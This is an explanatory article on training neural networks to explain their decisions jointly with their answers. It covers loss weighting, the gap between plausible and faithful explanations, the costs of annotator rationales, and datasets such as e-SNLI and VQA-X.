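# Training neural networks to explain their own decisions, and what explanation labels cost

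## Training a model to explain as well as answer

A neural network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones its trainers wanted. For instance, a network that identifies birds takes in a photograph and outputs a species. The training program computes the loss by comparing that species with the correct one, then adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the loss smaller. After many thousands of photographs, the network may be very good at naming birds, but it gives only the name, so a person who has to act on it or suspects it is wrong has no further information.

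There are two broad ways to get an explanation from a network. Post-hoc methods probe the finished network without changing it, for example by covering parts of the photograph and watching how the answer changes. The alternative is to train the network to produce an explanation along with its answer. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a survey for newcomers to the field, calls the usual method joint training. Trainers add an explanation task to the network's main prediction task and train it on both at once.

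### One network, two losses

A deep network is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. In the simplest form of joint training the two tasks share most of the stack. Near the top the network divides, and one branch outputs the species while the other outputs the explanation. Each branch has its own loss. The explanation loss compares the network's explanation with an explanation label, a target such as a sentence that a person wrote or a region that a person marked. Training then minimises a combination of the two, which Ras and colleagues give in a general form:

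$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(y_n,\hat{y}_n)+\mathcal{L}(e_n,\hat{e}_n)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and N for the number of training examples. The correct answer is y and the network's answer is ŷ. The explanation label is e and the network's explanation is ê. The weight α sets how much a wrong answer counts relative to a poor explanation.

### Four explanations of one photograph

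*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a western grebe. A network that identifies the bird in a photograph could explain its answer in a sentence that mentions the long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye. The eye matters because a description of a large bird with a white neck and a black back would fit a Laysan albatross equally well.

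A heatmap scores each part of the picture. If the network divides the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, the heatmap is 49 numbers, ideally highest over the head. Keeping only the few highest-scoring squares turns it into a highlight. A list of concepts, meaning properties with human names, might read "red eye: present, hooked beak: absent". A concept bottleneck model predicts the species from its concept scores alone. A network can also match the grebe's head with a prototype, a reference example learned in training, and display the two image patches side by side.

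These formats require very different work from annotators. A network that writes sentences normally needs sentences to imitate, and one that predicts concepts normally needs someone to label the concepts in each training picture. Prototypes usually need only the species names. Heatmaps can be trained with or without human annotation. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, note that the target heatmaps typically come from human annotators or from a post-hoc method applied to the training images. Some networks learn to select their own evidence without a target, by searching for a small part of the input that leads to the same answer as the whole.

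Ras and colleagues divide joint training into text explanation, model prototypes, and explanation association, which includes both highlights and concepts. This last group is too broad for counting label costs because it includes both networks that need expensive concept labels and networks that need no explanation labels.

### Answer first, explanation first, or both at once

The network of Hendricks and colleagues first predicts a species, then feeds that prediction and the image into the part that writes the sentence. This order is called predict-then-explain. Because the answer comes first, the sentence cannot have influenced it. The order also creates a mismatch between training and use. Trainers usually give the sentence-writing part the correct label during training, but in use it receives the network's own prediction, which is sometimes wrong. *Reason2Decide* (2025) addresses this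 by conditioning explanations on the correct label early in training and then switching to the model's own predictions.

Explain-then-predict reverses the order. In *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), one network looks at a picture and a statement about it and writes an explanation. A separate network reads only that explanation and decides whether the picture supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The label now really does depend on the text, at a small sacrifice in accuracy. (Strictly speaking this is not joint training, since the two networks train apart.)

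Language models that write out their reasoning before answering follow the same order, but they can still read the original input when they reach the answer, so the answer need not depend on the written reasons. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, measured how this order affects accuracy on Chinese-language tasks such as reading comprehension and detecting a writer's stance. They trained models on labels and on rationales, which are reasons for a label, written in this case by a larger model. Their smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, then averaged 77.0 when it answered directly and 65.5 when it wrote its reasons first. At 32 billion parameters the gap was smaller, with averages of 91.8 and 88.1 respectively. Annotators who reviewed a mid-sized model's errors found mostly misreadings of the text and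 little bad logic; a longer analysis gave the model more chances to make mistakes. In mathematics, where the answer depends on intermediate steps, writing them out first usually helps.

A network can also produce the answer and the explanation in parallel, with neither taking the other as input. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019) includes a network that predicts a label and an explanation from the same input. The image classifier of Yoshikawa and colleagues likewise produces class scores and a heatmap in one run. Only the shared layers connect the answer to the explanation in such a network.

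### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer.

An explanation can easily be plausible without reflecting how the classifier reached its answer. Suppose that every grebe in the training photographs sits on open water and hardly any other species does. The classifier may learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. The sentence branch, trained on what people write about grebes, still mentions the long white neck and the red eye. Both are in the picture, so a birdwatcher would accept the explanation. But painting out the water would change the classifier's answer, while painting out the eye would not.

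The formula for the combined loss shows why joint training can produce explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. When people supply the explanation labels, the explanation loss measures resemblance to what a person would write or mark. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that resemblance to human highlights is also a common measure of plausibility. No term in the loss compares the explanation with the network's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore classify text generators trained on human explanations as plausible, with no guarantee of faithfulness. They warn that a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending may be in the worst position of all.

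Hendricks and colleagues explicitly aimed for justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits the answer, rather than introspection, which describes how the network reached it. More fluent models can still give explanations that fit the evidence without describing how they reached the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an unsolved problem, partly because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available tests can disagree.

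### How much each loss should count

The weight α matters because the explanation loss can be much larger than the label loss. Suppose the label loss for one photograph is 0.5, and the explanation is 20 words long with a loss of 2 per word. Summed over the words, the explanation loss is 40. With α at 1, the total is 40.5, and the label accounts for only about 1 per cent of it. Cutting the explanation loss by 5 per cent lowers the total by 2, four times as much as a perfect label could. α would have to be 80 for the two terms to be equal.

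Making the two loss terms equal in size would not guarantee them equal influence on training, because the parameters respond to the slope of each loss, not its size. In practice, people try several weights and keep those that do best on held-out data. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) ran into this imbalance in *e-SNLI* and settled on 0.6 for the label and 0.4 for the explanation. With the numbers above, those weights would still give a label term of 0.3 and an explanation term of 16.

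Language-model training commonly averages the loss over all the words in a batch. The label in the example is then one of 21 words, and the ratio of 0.5 to 40 doesn't change. Shi and colleagues tried averaging the label words and the rationale words separately and then adding the two means, which would give 0.5 against 2. The table shows their average scores over five tasks, with the model answering directly.

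| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Label followed by rationale, one text | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Labels and rationales as separate examples, pooled loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Labels and rationales as separate examples, separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the separate losses beat plain label training at every model size, by 3.6 points for the smallest model and 0.4 for the largest. That method also put the label and the rationale for the same input into the same batch, so the separate losses may not account for the whole gain. Still, rationales that look useless or harmful under one loss can look useful under another, so when an experiment finds that explanations hurt, the choice of loss may be the reason.

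The choice of weight matters less for heatmaps, probably because averaging over the squares of the grid keeps the explanation loss moderate. Yoshikawa and colleagues varied the label weight from 0 to 1 and gave the explanation the remainder. Over ten image datasets, accuracy averaged 91.0 per cent with labels alone, 90.2 with a label weight of 0.9 and 88.6 with a weight of 0.1. Raising the label weight from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed the quality of the heatmaps. A version that kept the final output layer fixed was more accurate than at either of those weights, reaching 90.9 per cent with a label weight of 0.8.

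### Help and interference in the shared layers

A second task can improve the layers it shares with the main task. To mention a grebe's red eye, the network needs layers that detect eye colour, and the species branch can use them too. *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire* (Tang and Surdeanu, 2022) reports a similar benefit for text. Its network classifies the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence and labels the words that justify the classification. Training on both tasks together generally improved the classifier.

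However, *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) cites tests in which image classifiers with an added heatmap loss often did no better than classifiers trained on labels alone, and sometimes did worse. Researchers call this harm negative transfer and usually explain it in terms of gradients. A gradient lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. For example, if two shared parameters have a gradient of (1, 2) for the label loss and (1, −1) for the explanation loss, multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives −1. *CRLoMTL* (2026) describes a negative sum as a common indicator of conflict, meaning that a small training step on one loss alone raises the other.

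In *FISHER*, Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2026) attribute problems in fish recognition to this kind of conflict, when one network marks body parts, predicts traits such as fin shape, and names the species. They chain the tasks from parts to traits to species. The species loss can still adjust the layers that all three tasks share, but a block stops it from altering the representations specific to parts and traits. Accuracy on the rarest species rose by 13.4 per cent over strong baselines, though the design changes several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the block alone.

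*Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) acknowledges that the extent to which conflicting gradients cause negative transfer is unsettled. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with a small model whose two tasks shared every parameter. Across 63 training configurations, the direction of the gradients early in training poorly predicted the finished model's combined performance on the two tasks, and suppressing the conflict left that performance about the same. Neither task involved explanation, and the data were coloured grids of 25 cells, so the result casts some doubt on the idea but does not refute it. It does suggest measuring any damage from an added explanation task by comparing accuracy with and without it, rather than inferring the damage from gradients.

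### Accuracy, compute and annotation

Training a model to explain its answers can reduce its accuracy on the main task and increase the compute needed for training. Ras and colleagues expect joint training to need more computing power because there is more to train and the optimisation is harder. Making the explanation labels can also take a lot of compute. Yoshikawa and colleagues made theirs by running a classifier on 500 altered copies of each training image. Once trained, however, their network produces a heatmap in the same run as its answer, while the post-hoc method they used for the labels typically needs hundreds of runs per image. A written explanation saves less compute because the model has to generate it word by word.

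Annotation is the remaining cost, and often the hardest to avoid. The bird photographs that Hendricks and colleagues used come from a public collection of 11,788 images covering 200 species. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) lists 312 attributes, 15 part locations and five sentences for each image. The collection therefore needs nearly 59,000 sentences and, if annotators mark every attribute on every image, about 3.7 million attribute marks, in addition to 11,788 species labels. Hendricks and colleagues say that attributes require expert annotators and that the list must be revised with each new species. They used the sentences instead, which people wrote to describe the birds, not to explain why any bird belongs to its species.

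## From 2007: annotators mark the evidence behind their labels

Explanation labels take less work to produce when annotators can point to the evidence instead of describing it. A person who decides that a film review is favourable has usually noticed a few phrases that led to that decision, and can highlight them while reading. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed collecting these highlights, which they called rationales, along with the labels.

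The highlights were meant to get more accuracy from fewer labelled documents, not to make a classifier explain its decisions. A review contains hundreds of words, and the label "positive" doesn't show which ones made it positive. A learning program has to work that out by comparing many reviews, and highlights narrow the search. The finished classifier still outputs only a label.

### Contrast documents

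The classifier was a support vector machine, a standard method of the time and much simpler than a deep network. It has one weight for each of the 17,744 words and punctuation marks in its vocabulary, and adds up the weights of the items that occur in a review. It classifies the review as favourable if the total is above zero and unfavourable if it is below. Training favours small weights that put each training review on the correct side of zero by a margin of at least 1, with a penalty for each review that falls short.

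Zaidan and colleagues added a second requirement. For each highlighted phrase they made a copy of the review without that phrase, called a contrast document. The copy lacks some of the evidence that the annotator relied on, so the classifier should be less sure of it than of the original:

$$y\,(w\cdot x-w\cdot v)\ \ge\ \mu\,(1-\xi)$$

Here x is the original review, v is the contrast document and w is the list of weights, so w·x and w·v are the two scores. The label y is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. μ sets how large the gap between the scores should be, and ξ, which is never negative, measures how far the actual gap falls short of μ. Training minimises these shortfalls together with the ordinary label penalties, and a separate weight sets how much the shortfalls count, much like the weight in joint training.

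Suppose an annotator highlights "enchanting romance" and "flashy kicks" in a favourable review that scores 1.4. Removing the first phrase lowers the score to 0.9, and removing the second lowers it to 1.3. If μ is 0.3, the first gap (0.5) is large enough but the second (0.1) is not. Either training must raise the combined weight of "flashy" and "kicks", or ξ must be at least two thirds. Both contrast documents still score above zero, which is acceptable because a favourable review with one phrase missing is usually still favourable.

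In this classifier, the gap is the total weight of the words that disappear when the phrase is removed, scaled for the length of the review. The constraint therefore pushes up the combined weight of the highlighted words, and the training program divides that weight among them. The annotator doesn't need to know that the classifier works with single words.

### Accuracy on film reviews

One of the researchers highlighted an average of 8.55 phrases in each of 1,800 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, already knowing which reviews were favourable. Another 200 reviews served as the test set. With 1,600 training reviews, the ordinary support vector machine classified 88.5 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Adding the contrast documents raised accuracy to 92.2 per cent, removing about a third of the errors.

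Deleting all the highlighted phrases from the training reviews made the ordinary classifier significantly worse, so the phrases held much of the useful evidence. But training on the phrases alone made it even worse. The contrast method does well partly because it keeps the whole review and uses the highlights only as hints.

Highlighting rationales in half of the reviews gave most of the benefit. With 800 training reviews, accuracy was 86.9 per cent without rationales, 89.2 per cent with rationales in half of the reviews and 89.3 per cent with rationales in all of them. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy was 91.7 per cent with rationales in half of them.

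If highlighting doubles the time per review, 800 reviews with rationales take about as long as 1,600 without. The accuracies are 89.3 and 88.5 per cent, a difference of fewer than two reviews in a test set of 200, so I would call it a tie if the budget were fixed in hours. Highlighting only half of the 800 would take a quarter less time for almost the same accuracy, which seems a better use of time. Rationales have a clearer advantage when labelled documents are scarce or when adding more no longer helps. Even then, Zaidan and colleagues did not establish that adding rationales was significantly better than adding documents.

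### How long highlighting took

Zaidan and colleagues measured the extra time in a separate study of 150 reviews, split into three groups of 50. In the first group, annotators chose only the label. In the second, they were given the label and had to highlight phrases that supported it, and in the third they did both. Two of the researchers, AX and AY, took part in a pilot. Two paid students, A1 and A2, then worked under more controlled conditions, with the same software and a mixed task order so that practice would not favour any one task. The table gives the times in seconds per kilobyte of text (about a thousand characters). Reviews averaged roughly four kilobytes.

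| Annotator | Phrases per review | Label only | Phrases only | Label and phrases | Both, relative to label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5.0 | 15.1 | 23.8 | 23.9 | 1.6 times |
| A2 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 32.2 | 30.3 | 4.5 times |
| AX | 6.5 | 9.0 | 14.5 | 17.3 | 1.9 times |
| AY | 11.4 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 60.6 | 2.4 times |

For three of the four annotators, labelling with rationales took roughly twice as long as labelling alone. A2's ratio was much higher because A2 labelled a review in about 28 seconds, faster than anyone else. A2 was not slow at highlighting, since AY took twice as long as A2 on the combined task. The ratio therefore depends on how quickly people choose a label as well as on how long they spend marking phrases.

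Zaidan and colleagues say the overhead is modest because annotators already have to find some evidence to choose a label, and highlighting only makes it explicit. All four annotators were faster doing both tasks together than separately, with time savings ranging from 4 per cent for AY to 38 per cent for A1. Crowd workers in *ER-Test* (2022) saved no time, taking 263 seconds to do both, compared with 141 for labelling and 110 for highlighting.

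Annotators were also told not to hunt for every phrase and were allowed to skim plot summaries, which kept the work light. Marking all the evidence takes longer. In the 2007 study, the label and phrases together took roughly one to four minutes per review. For *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets for testing models that give rationales, hired annotators spent an average of five minutes marking all the evidence in each film review. Medical professionals who marked documents for another *ERASER* dataset needed 31 minutes each.

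The annotators agreed less about the evidence than about the labels. All four chose the same label for 89 per cent of the reviews. If any overlap counts as a match, 76 to 91 per cent of each person's phrases matched a phrase from at least one of the others. Between pairs, the figure ranged from 40 to 80 per cent, largely because some people marked more than others. AY's highlights matched 80 per cent of A1's, while A1's matched only 40 per cent of AY's. A model scored against one person's highlights can therefore lose marks for choosing evidence that another person would have accepted. Occasionally two people used the same words to support opposite labels. AX highlighted a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for a positive label, and AY highlighted part of it as support for a negative one.

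### A model of the annotator

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, replaced the contrast documents with a model of how a person highlights. Leaving out two terms that keep the parameters small, training maximises

$$\sum_n \log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\;+\;C\sum_n \log p_\phi(r_n\mid x_n,y_n,\theta)$$

The first sum is larger when the classifier, with word weights θ, gives the correct labels y a high probability. The second is larger when the annotator's highlights r are probable given those weights. The parameters φ describe the annotator's habits, such as how long the highlighted phrases are, whether they end at punctuation, and how closely they match the words with large weights in the classifier.

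This is close to joint training, but with a restriction on the highlighting model. If an annotator keeps highlighting "great", a separate explanation branch could learn that "great" attracts highlights while the classifier went on relying on other words. Zaidan and Eisner deliberately prevented this by giving their highlighting model no parameter for "great" itself, so training can fit the highlights only by raising the word's weight in the classifier.

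The two sums were badly unbalanced, as the losses in *e-SNLI* would be ten years later. One hundred reviews supply 100 labels but about 74,000 decisions about whether a word is inside or outside a highlight. Without the weight C, the highlights improved but classification got worse. C was typically between 1/300 and 1/50.

Zaidan and Eisner tested the method on highlights from four people, using 100 training reviews from each. Rationales raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points over a similar classifier trained on labels alone, while contrast documents raised the support vector machine's accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The new method also did better on the larger set of reviews, although the difference was not significant at three of the training sizes. Fitting φ to the person who made the highlights usually worked better than fitting it to someone else.

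### Outlines on photographs

Contrast documents are easy to make because it is normal for a text not to contain a given word. Removing part of a photograph is harder, because painting a region black adds a black shape that the classifier may treat as evidence. In *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition*, Donahue and Grauman (2011) avoided this problem by leaving the pixels unchanged. Their classifier used a collection of small local patterns from each image, and they removed the patterns inside a region that the annotator had outlined. They also let annotators name influential attributes, such as a smile, and made contrast examples by lowering the scores for those attributes.

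With outlines, the method beat the best of three alternatives on 13 of 15 kinds of scene, mostly by small amounts. Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks the right pictures first. For kitchens, it rose from 0.120 with labels alone to 0.140 with outlines.

Donahue and Grauman also argue that rationales can save annotation time. In a test on photographs of men that website visitors had rated for attractiveness, 25 examples per class with outlines gave 55.4 per cent accuracy, and 100 without outlines gave 54.9. They estimate that drawing an outline less than quadruples the time per picture, so the smaller outlined set would take less time to annotate. The evidence is weak, because guessing would give 50 per cent and the researchers drew those outlines themselves. With outlines from crowd workers, accuracy was 53.7 per cent, below the result for 100 plain labels.

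### Crowd workers who needed two extra seconds

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, found that experienced workers needed hardly any extra time to give rationales for their judgements. The researchers had expected rationales to double the time and had paid double for them in a pilot. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, saw a search topic and a web page and rated the page's relevance on a four-point scale. In one version of the job, they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported their judgement.

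The main study collected five judgements on each of 700 pages for each version. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 27 seconds without an excerpt and 29 seconds with one. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, an expanded account of the same work, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) suggest that both versions take the same mental effort once workers know the job. The explanation from 2007 was essentially the same, but the overhead was much larger then.

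Most of the difference probably comes from the number of passages. The film annotators marked 5 to 11 phrases per review, while a crowd worker could stop at the first suitable passage. Each 2007 annotator spent about 5 to 11 extra seconds per phrase. At that rate, marking one excerpt would lengthen a 27-second judgement by 20 to 40 per cent, well short of doubling it. Kutlu and colleagues add that picking out individual words may be less intuitive than copying sentences, and that the film annotators may have been more thoughtful.

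The two-second figure also describes only workers who reached 20 tasks. They made up just 8 per cent of the roughly 415 workers on each version, although they supplied about half of the judgements. Their times fell more slowly with practice when they had to provide excerpts, so excerpts would add more time in a small job with new workers. Both versions paid five cents in the main study, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have avoided the version that looked longer, abandoned it or rushed it. In about 10 per cent of cases, instead of giving an excerpt, workers typed a set phrase meaning that the text had not helped.

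A single passage can show that a page is relevant, but not that the rest of the page is irrelevant. This further complication is rare in film reviews. Workers who rejected a page sometimes pasted in an error message or placeholder Latin, or just wrote "N/A". These entries help a person check the work, but they would make poor training targets for a model.

Asking for evidence improved the labels even when the researchers ignored the excerpts. Single judgements matched the official relevant-or-not label 80 per cent of the time, up from 65 per cent, and the majority vote of five workers improved from 84 to 92 per cent. Experience doesn't seem to explain the gain, because in the 43 per cent of the data that wasn't later lost, both new and experienced workers were more accurate when they had to give an excerpt. McDonnell and colleagues suspect that people think harder, and cheat less, when they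 have to produce evidence. Three judgements with excerpts came close to 90 per cent accuracy, better than five without, so collecting excerpts can save enough on labelling to cover its cost even if no model is trained on them. The researchers didn't train a classifier on the excerpts in either account, so it remains unclear how useful one quick excerpt is as a training signal. The film data are somewhat encouraging, since keeping a random share of the phrases in every review worked about as well as keeping all the phrases in the same share of reviews.

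### Written reasons and passive recording

Marking evidence costs little, but writing justifications costs more. Kutlu and colleagues describe an earlier crowdsourcing experiment by Drapeau and colleagues in which workers justified their answers in their own words. The justifications cost extra, and spending the same budget on more labels instead gave higher accuracy.

Zaidan and colleagues suggested collecting rationales passively, by tracking the annotator's eyes. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, tried this with ordinary webcams and found that gaze data and hand-marked rationales gave similar rankings of explanation methods. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses mouse movements, on the grounds that webcams are usually too imprecise to follow reading.

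Recordings that take no extra time may carry less information, however. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how to simulate individual people's preferences, logged 21 evaluators' on-screen activity while they made judgements that took just under a minute each. The logging added no time. The evaluators also explained their reasons aloud afterwards, which cost far more than anything else in the study. Those spoken reasons were the most informative data for the simulation, and the activity logs contributed least.

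## From 2016: networks that write a justification

The rationales of 2007 helped train classifiers that still output only a label. In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues built a network that also writes a justification for its label. Their training sentences only described the birds, so a network that imitated those sentences would not learn to justify calling a bird a grebe.

### A reward for sentences that identify the species

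Hendricks and colleagues started from an existing bird classifier with an accuracy of 84 per cent and used its inner layers as a summary of the photograph. A second network writes the sentence one word at a time. At each step it takes in the previous word, the summary of the photograph and the species, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training minimises

$$L_R-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(C\mid\tilde w)\big]$$

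The first term, L_R, is the ordinary loss for predicting each next word of a sentence written by a person. For the second term, the network generates a sentence w̃. A separate text classifier, which is not given the photograph, estimates the probability that w̃ describes the correct species C, and that probability is the reward. E is the average over the sentences the network might generate, and λ sets the weight of the reward.

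The network draws each word at random from its probabilities, and this step has no gradient for ordinary training to use. Hendricks and colleagues therefore used a reinforcement learning method that makes each sampled sentence more probable in proportion to its reward. If a sentence about grey wings has a reward of 0.02 and one about a red eye has a reward of 0.4, the update for the second is weighted 20 times as heavily. The text classifier was inaccurate, recognising the species from only 22 per cent of sentences written by people, but with 200 species to choose from, this was still enough to be useful.

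Two experienced birdwatchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the network on 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, and a version with neither the species nor the reward had 3.11. Random ordering would give 3, so these differences are small. A version that received only the species name, not the photograph, came second with 2.92, so the birdwatchers judged that a stock sentence about the species explained the classification almost as well as a sentence about the bird in the picture.

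The species name could also override the picture. When Hendricks and colleagues paired a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", the network mentioned colours that the bird didn't have. When a predict-then-explain network gives a wrong answer, its description can therefore be false too.

### A reason and a place to look

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected sentences that people wrote specifically as explanations. For the VQA-X dataset, crowd workers justified answers to questions about photographs, such as whether a meal is healthy. The researchers left out questions such as what colour a banana is, because people struggle to justify something they simply see. VQA-X has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs. For ACT-X, workers explained how they could tell what a person in a photograph was doing, in at least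 ten words and without naming the activity. ACT-X has 54,090 explanations, three for each of its 18,030 photographs.

The model answers first. A second part takes in the photograph, the question and the answer, and spreads a fixed amount of weight over a 14 by 14 grid. The squares with the most weight contribute most to the sentence the model writes next, and the grid also serves as a heatmap. The training data didn't include any marked regions, so the model learned where to put the weight only from the sentences. Crowd workers marked regions on some photographs for testing.

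Park and colleagues measured the benefit of real explanations by training one version of the model on descriptions of the same kinds of photograph instead. Judges compared each model's sentences with a person's explanation on 1,000 examples from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of sentences that at least two of three judges considered as good as the person's or better.

| Training sentences | Heatmap | VQA-X | ACT-X |
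|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Yes | 34.5 | 22.9 |
| Explanations | No | 40.1 | 21.4 |
| Explanations | Yes | 45.1 | 38.2 |

Training on explanations clearly helped when the model also had its heatmap. For activities, a model trained on explanations without the heatmap did no better than one trained on descriptions with it.

The heatmap also matched the regions people marked better than the heatmap inside the answering part of the model did. The correlation was 0.34 rather than 0.22 on VQA-X, and 0.39 rather than 0.01 on ACT-X. Park and colleagues conclude that learning to write explanations improves pointing. However, the model used the answering part's heatmap to reach its answer, so that heatmap is still the better guide to which regions the model used. The improvement is in plausibility.

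In another test, people saw a photograph, the correct answer and the model's explanation, and guessed whether the model had answered correctly. Explanations raised their success rate from 57.5 to 70 per cent on VQA-X and from 51.5 to 80.5 per cent on ACT-X. This large practical benefit probably arises because the model writes its explanation to fit its own answer, so a sentence about a vacuum cleaner reveals that the model chose "vacuuming". Someone who knows the correct answer is "mowing the lawn" can then spot the mistake without learning anything about how the model made it.

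### Collecting e-SNLI

These experiments compared explanations with one another, but Camburu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of a network trained with explanations to that of the same network trained without them. They used a task called natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For example, a premise about an adult holding a stick contradicts the hypothesis that the adult is walking away empty-handed, because holding a stick means using a hand.

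The Stanford collection for this task, SNLI, contains 570,000 labelled pairs. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in its contradictory hypotheses, so a network that never sees the premise can get 67 per cent of the labels right. Explanations are much harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. Camburu and colleagues trained two similar networks on only the hypotheses. On the first 100 test examples, one predicted 66 labels correctly, while the other wrote about 7 correct explanations.

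The researchers hired 6,325 workers on Mechanical Turk to write one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. Workers saw the correct label and, before writing, highlighted the words that mattered most. They had to highlight at least one word in the premise for an entailment, and at least one in each sentence for a contradiction. For a neutral pair, they could highlight only the hypothesis, which contains the unsupported claim.

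Workers then wrote the explanation, using at least half of the highlighted words and some words of their own to connect them. The web page rejected entries of fewer than three words and copies of either sentence. Many workers still used formulas such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed these formulas, searched the dataset for close matches and had workers redo the 11 per cent of explanations that matched.

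The researchers graded 1,000 explanations by hand, with partial credit for incomplete ones, and found an error rate of 9.62 per cent. The rate was 7.26 per cent for neutral pairs, 9.38 for contradictions and 19.55 for entailments. The three labels are about equally common and these rates average 12 per cent, so the overall figure looks slightly low. Entailments were hardest because one good reason is enough to explain a neutral pair or a contradiction, but a full explanation of an entailment has to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise doesn't repeat, and workers often justified only one.

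### Correct labels, incorrect explanations

Camburu and colleagues added a sentence writer to an existing network for the task. The network turns the premise into a list of 4,096 numbers, u, and the hypothesis into another, v. It then joins four lists end to end:

$$f=[\,u,\;v,\;|u-v|,\;u\odot v\,]$$

The third list contains the differences between matching entries, and the fourth contains their products. The label classifier and the explanation generator both use f, so both losses train the layers that produce u and v. To tie the explanation to the label, the generator starts with the label as its first word.

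The researchers tried label weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and four sizes for the part of the network that writes explanations. They chose the combination with the highest label accuracy on validation data, without considering the quality of the explanations. That combination used a label weight of 0.6 and the smallest size.

Over five training runs, the network averaged 83.96 per cent accuracy with explanations and 84.01 per cent without. Results varied by about 0.25 points from run to run, so the difference is negligible. Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 test examples by hand. The network labelled 80 of them correctly, but only 34.68 per cent of its explanations for those 80 were correct.

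BLEU, an automatic score, would have hidden this. It measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Compared with two human explanations of the same pair, the network's explanations scored 22.40 and a third human explanation scored 22.51, so by this measure the network wrote about as well as people do.

The researchers also reversed the order, so that a second network predicted the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.59 per cent, but 49.8 per cent of the explanations were correct. They then added attention, which lets the explanation network draw on individual words of the premise and hypothesis as it writes. That raised correct explanations to 64.27 per cent and accuracy to 81.71 per cent.

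Factors other than the order may also have improved the explanations. Camburu and colleagues chose the explain-then-predict writer for how well it predicted people's explanations, not for label accuracy, and it was twice the size. Attention accounts for about half of the total gain, and they didn't try it in the network that answers first. With only 80 to 100 graded examples, each percentage could be off by about ten points. The gap between 34.68 and 64.27 is too wide to be chance, but the gap between 34.68 and 49.8 is less certain.

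Even when a label depends on the explanation, it may not depend on good reasons. A network that read only people's explanations recovered the label 96.83 per cent of the time, partly because people phrase explanations differently for each of the three labels. An explanation that begins "Just because" nearly always belongs to a neutral pair, whatever comes next. Such wording gives away the answer without giving a reason for it, a problem called label leakage. Researchers later found that e-SNLI models can also write explanations that contradict one another.

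Explanations also transferred less well than labels to unfamiliar text. On MultiNLI, which covers many kinds of speech and writing, the network trained on e-SNLI got 57.16 per cent of the labels right, compared with 57 per cent for the version without explanations. Camburu and colleagues graded 100 examples, and only 1.92 per cent of the explanations given with a correct label were correct. Most were nonsense or off topic. On SICK-E, another inference dataset, 30.64 per cent of the explanations given with a correct label were correct, close to the result on familiar data.

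Training on explanations also made the network's sentence lists modestly more useful in other language tasks. Across ten such tasks, the version trained with explanations was significantly better than the label-only version on four and worse on one. A control version, which learned to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of explaining them, was worse than the label-only version on six and better on two. The content of the explanations seems to have mattered, since practice at writing sentences did not produce the same gain.

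### The same trade-off with photographs

The premises in SNLI began as captions for photographs. *e-SNLI-VE* replaces each premise with its photograph and reuses the labels and explanations, which gives about 530,000 training pairs. This saved a lot of writing, but photographs show more than their captions mention. For example, a caption may not say whether a crowd is outdoors when the photograph makes it obvious. As a result, about 31 per cent of the neutral labels were wrong. The researchers paid for new labels and explanations for the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, but left the training set as it was. In a sample of the reused explanations, only 57 per cent were relevant to the photograph.

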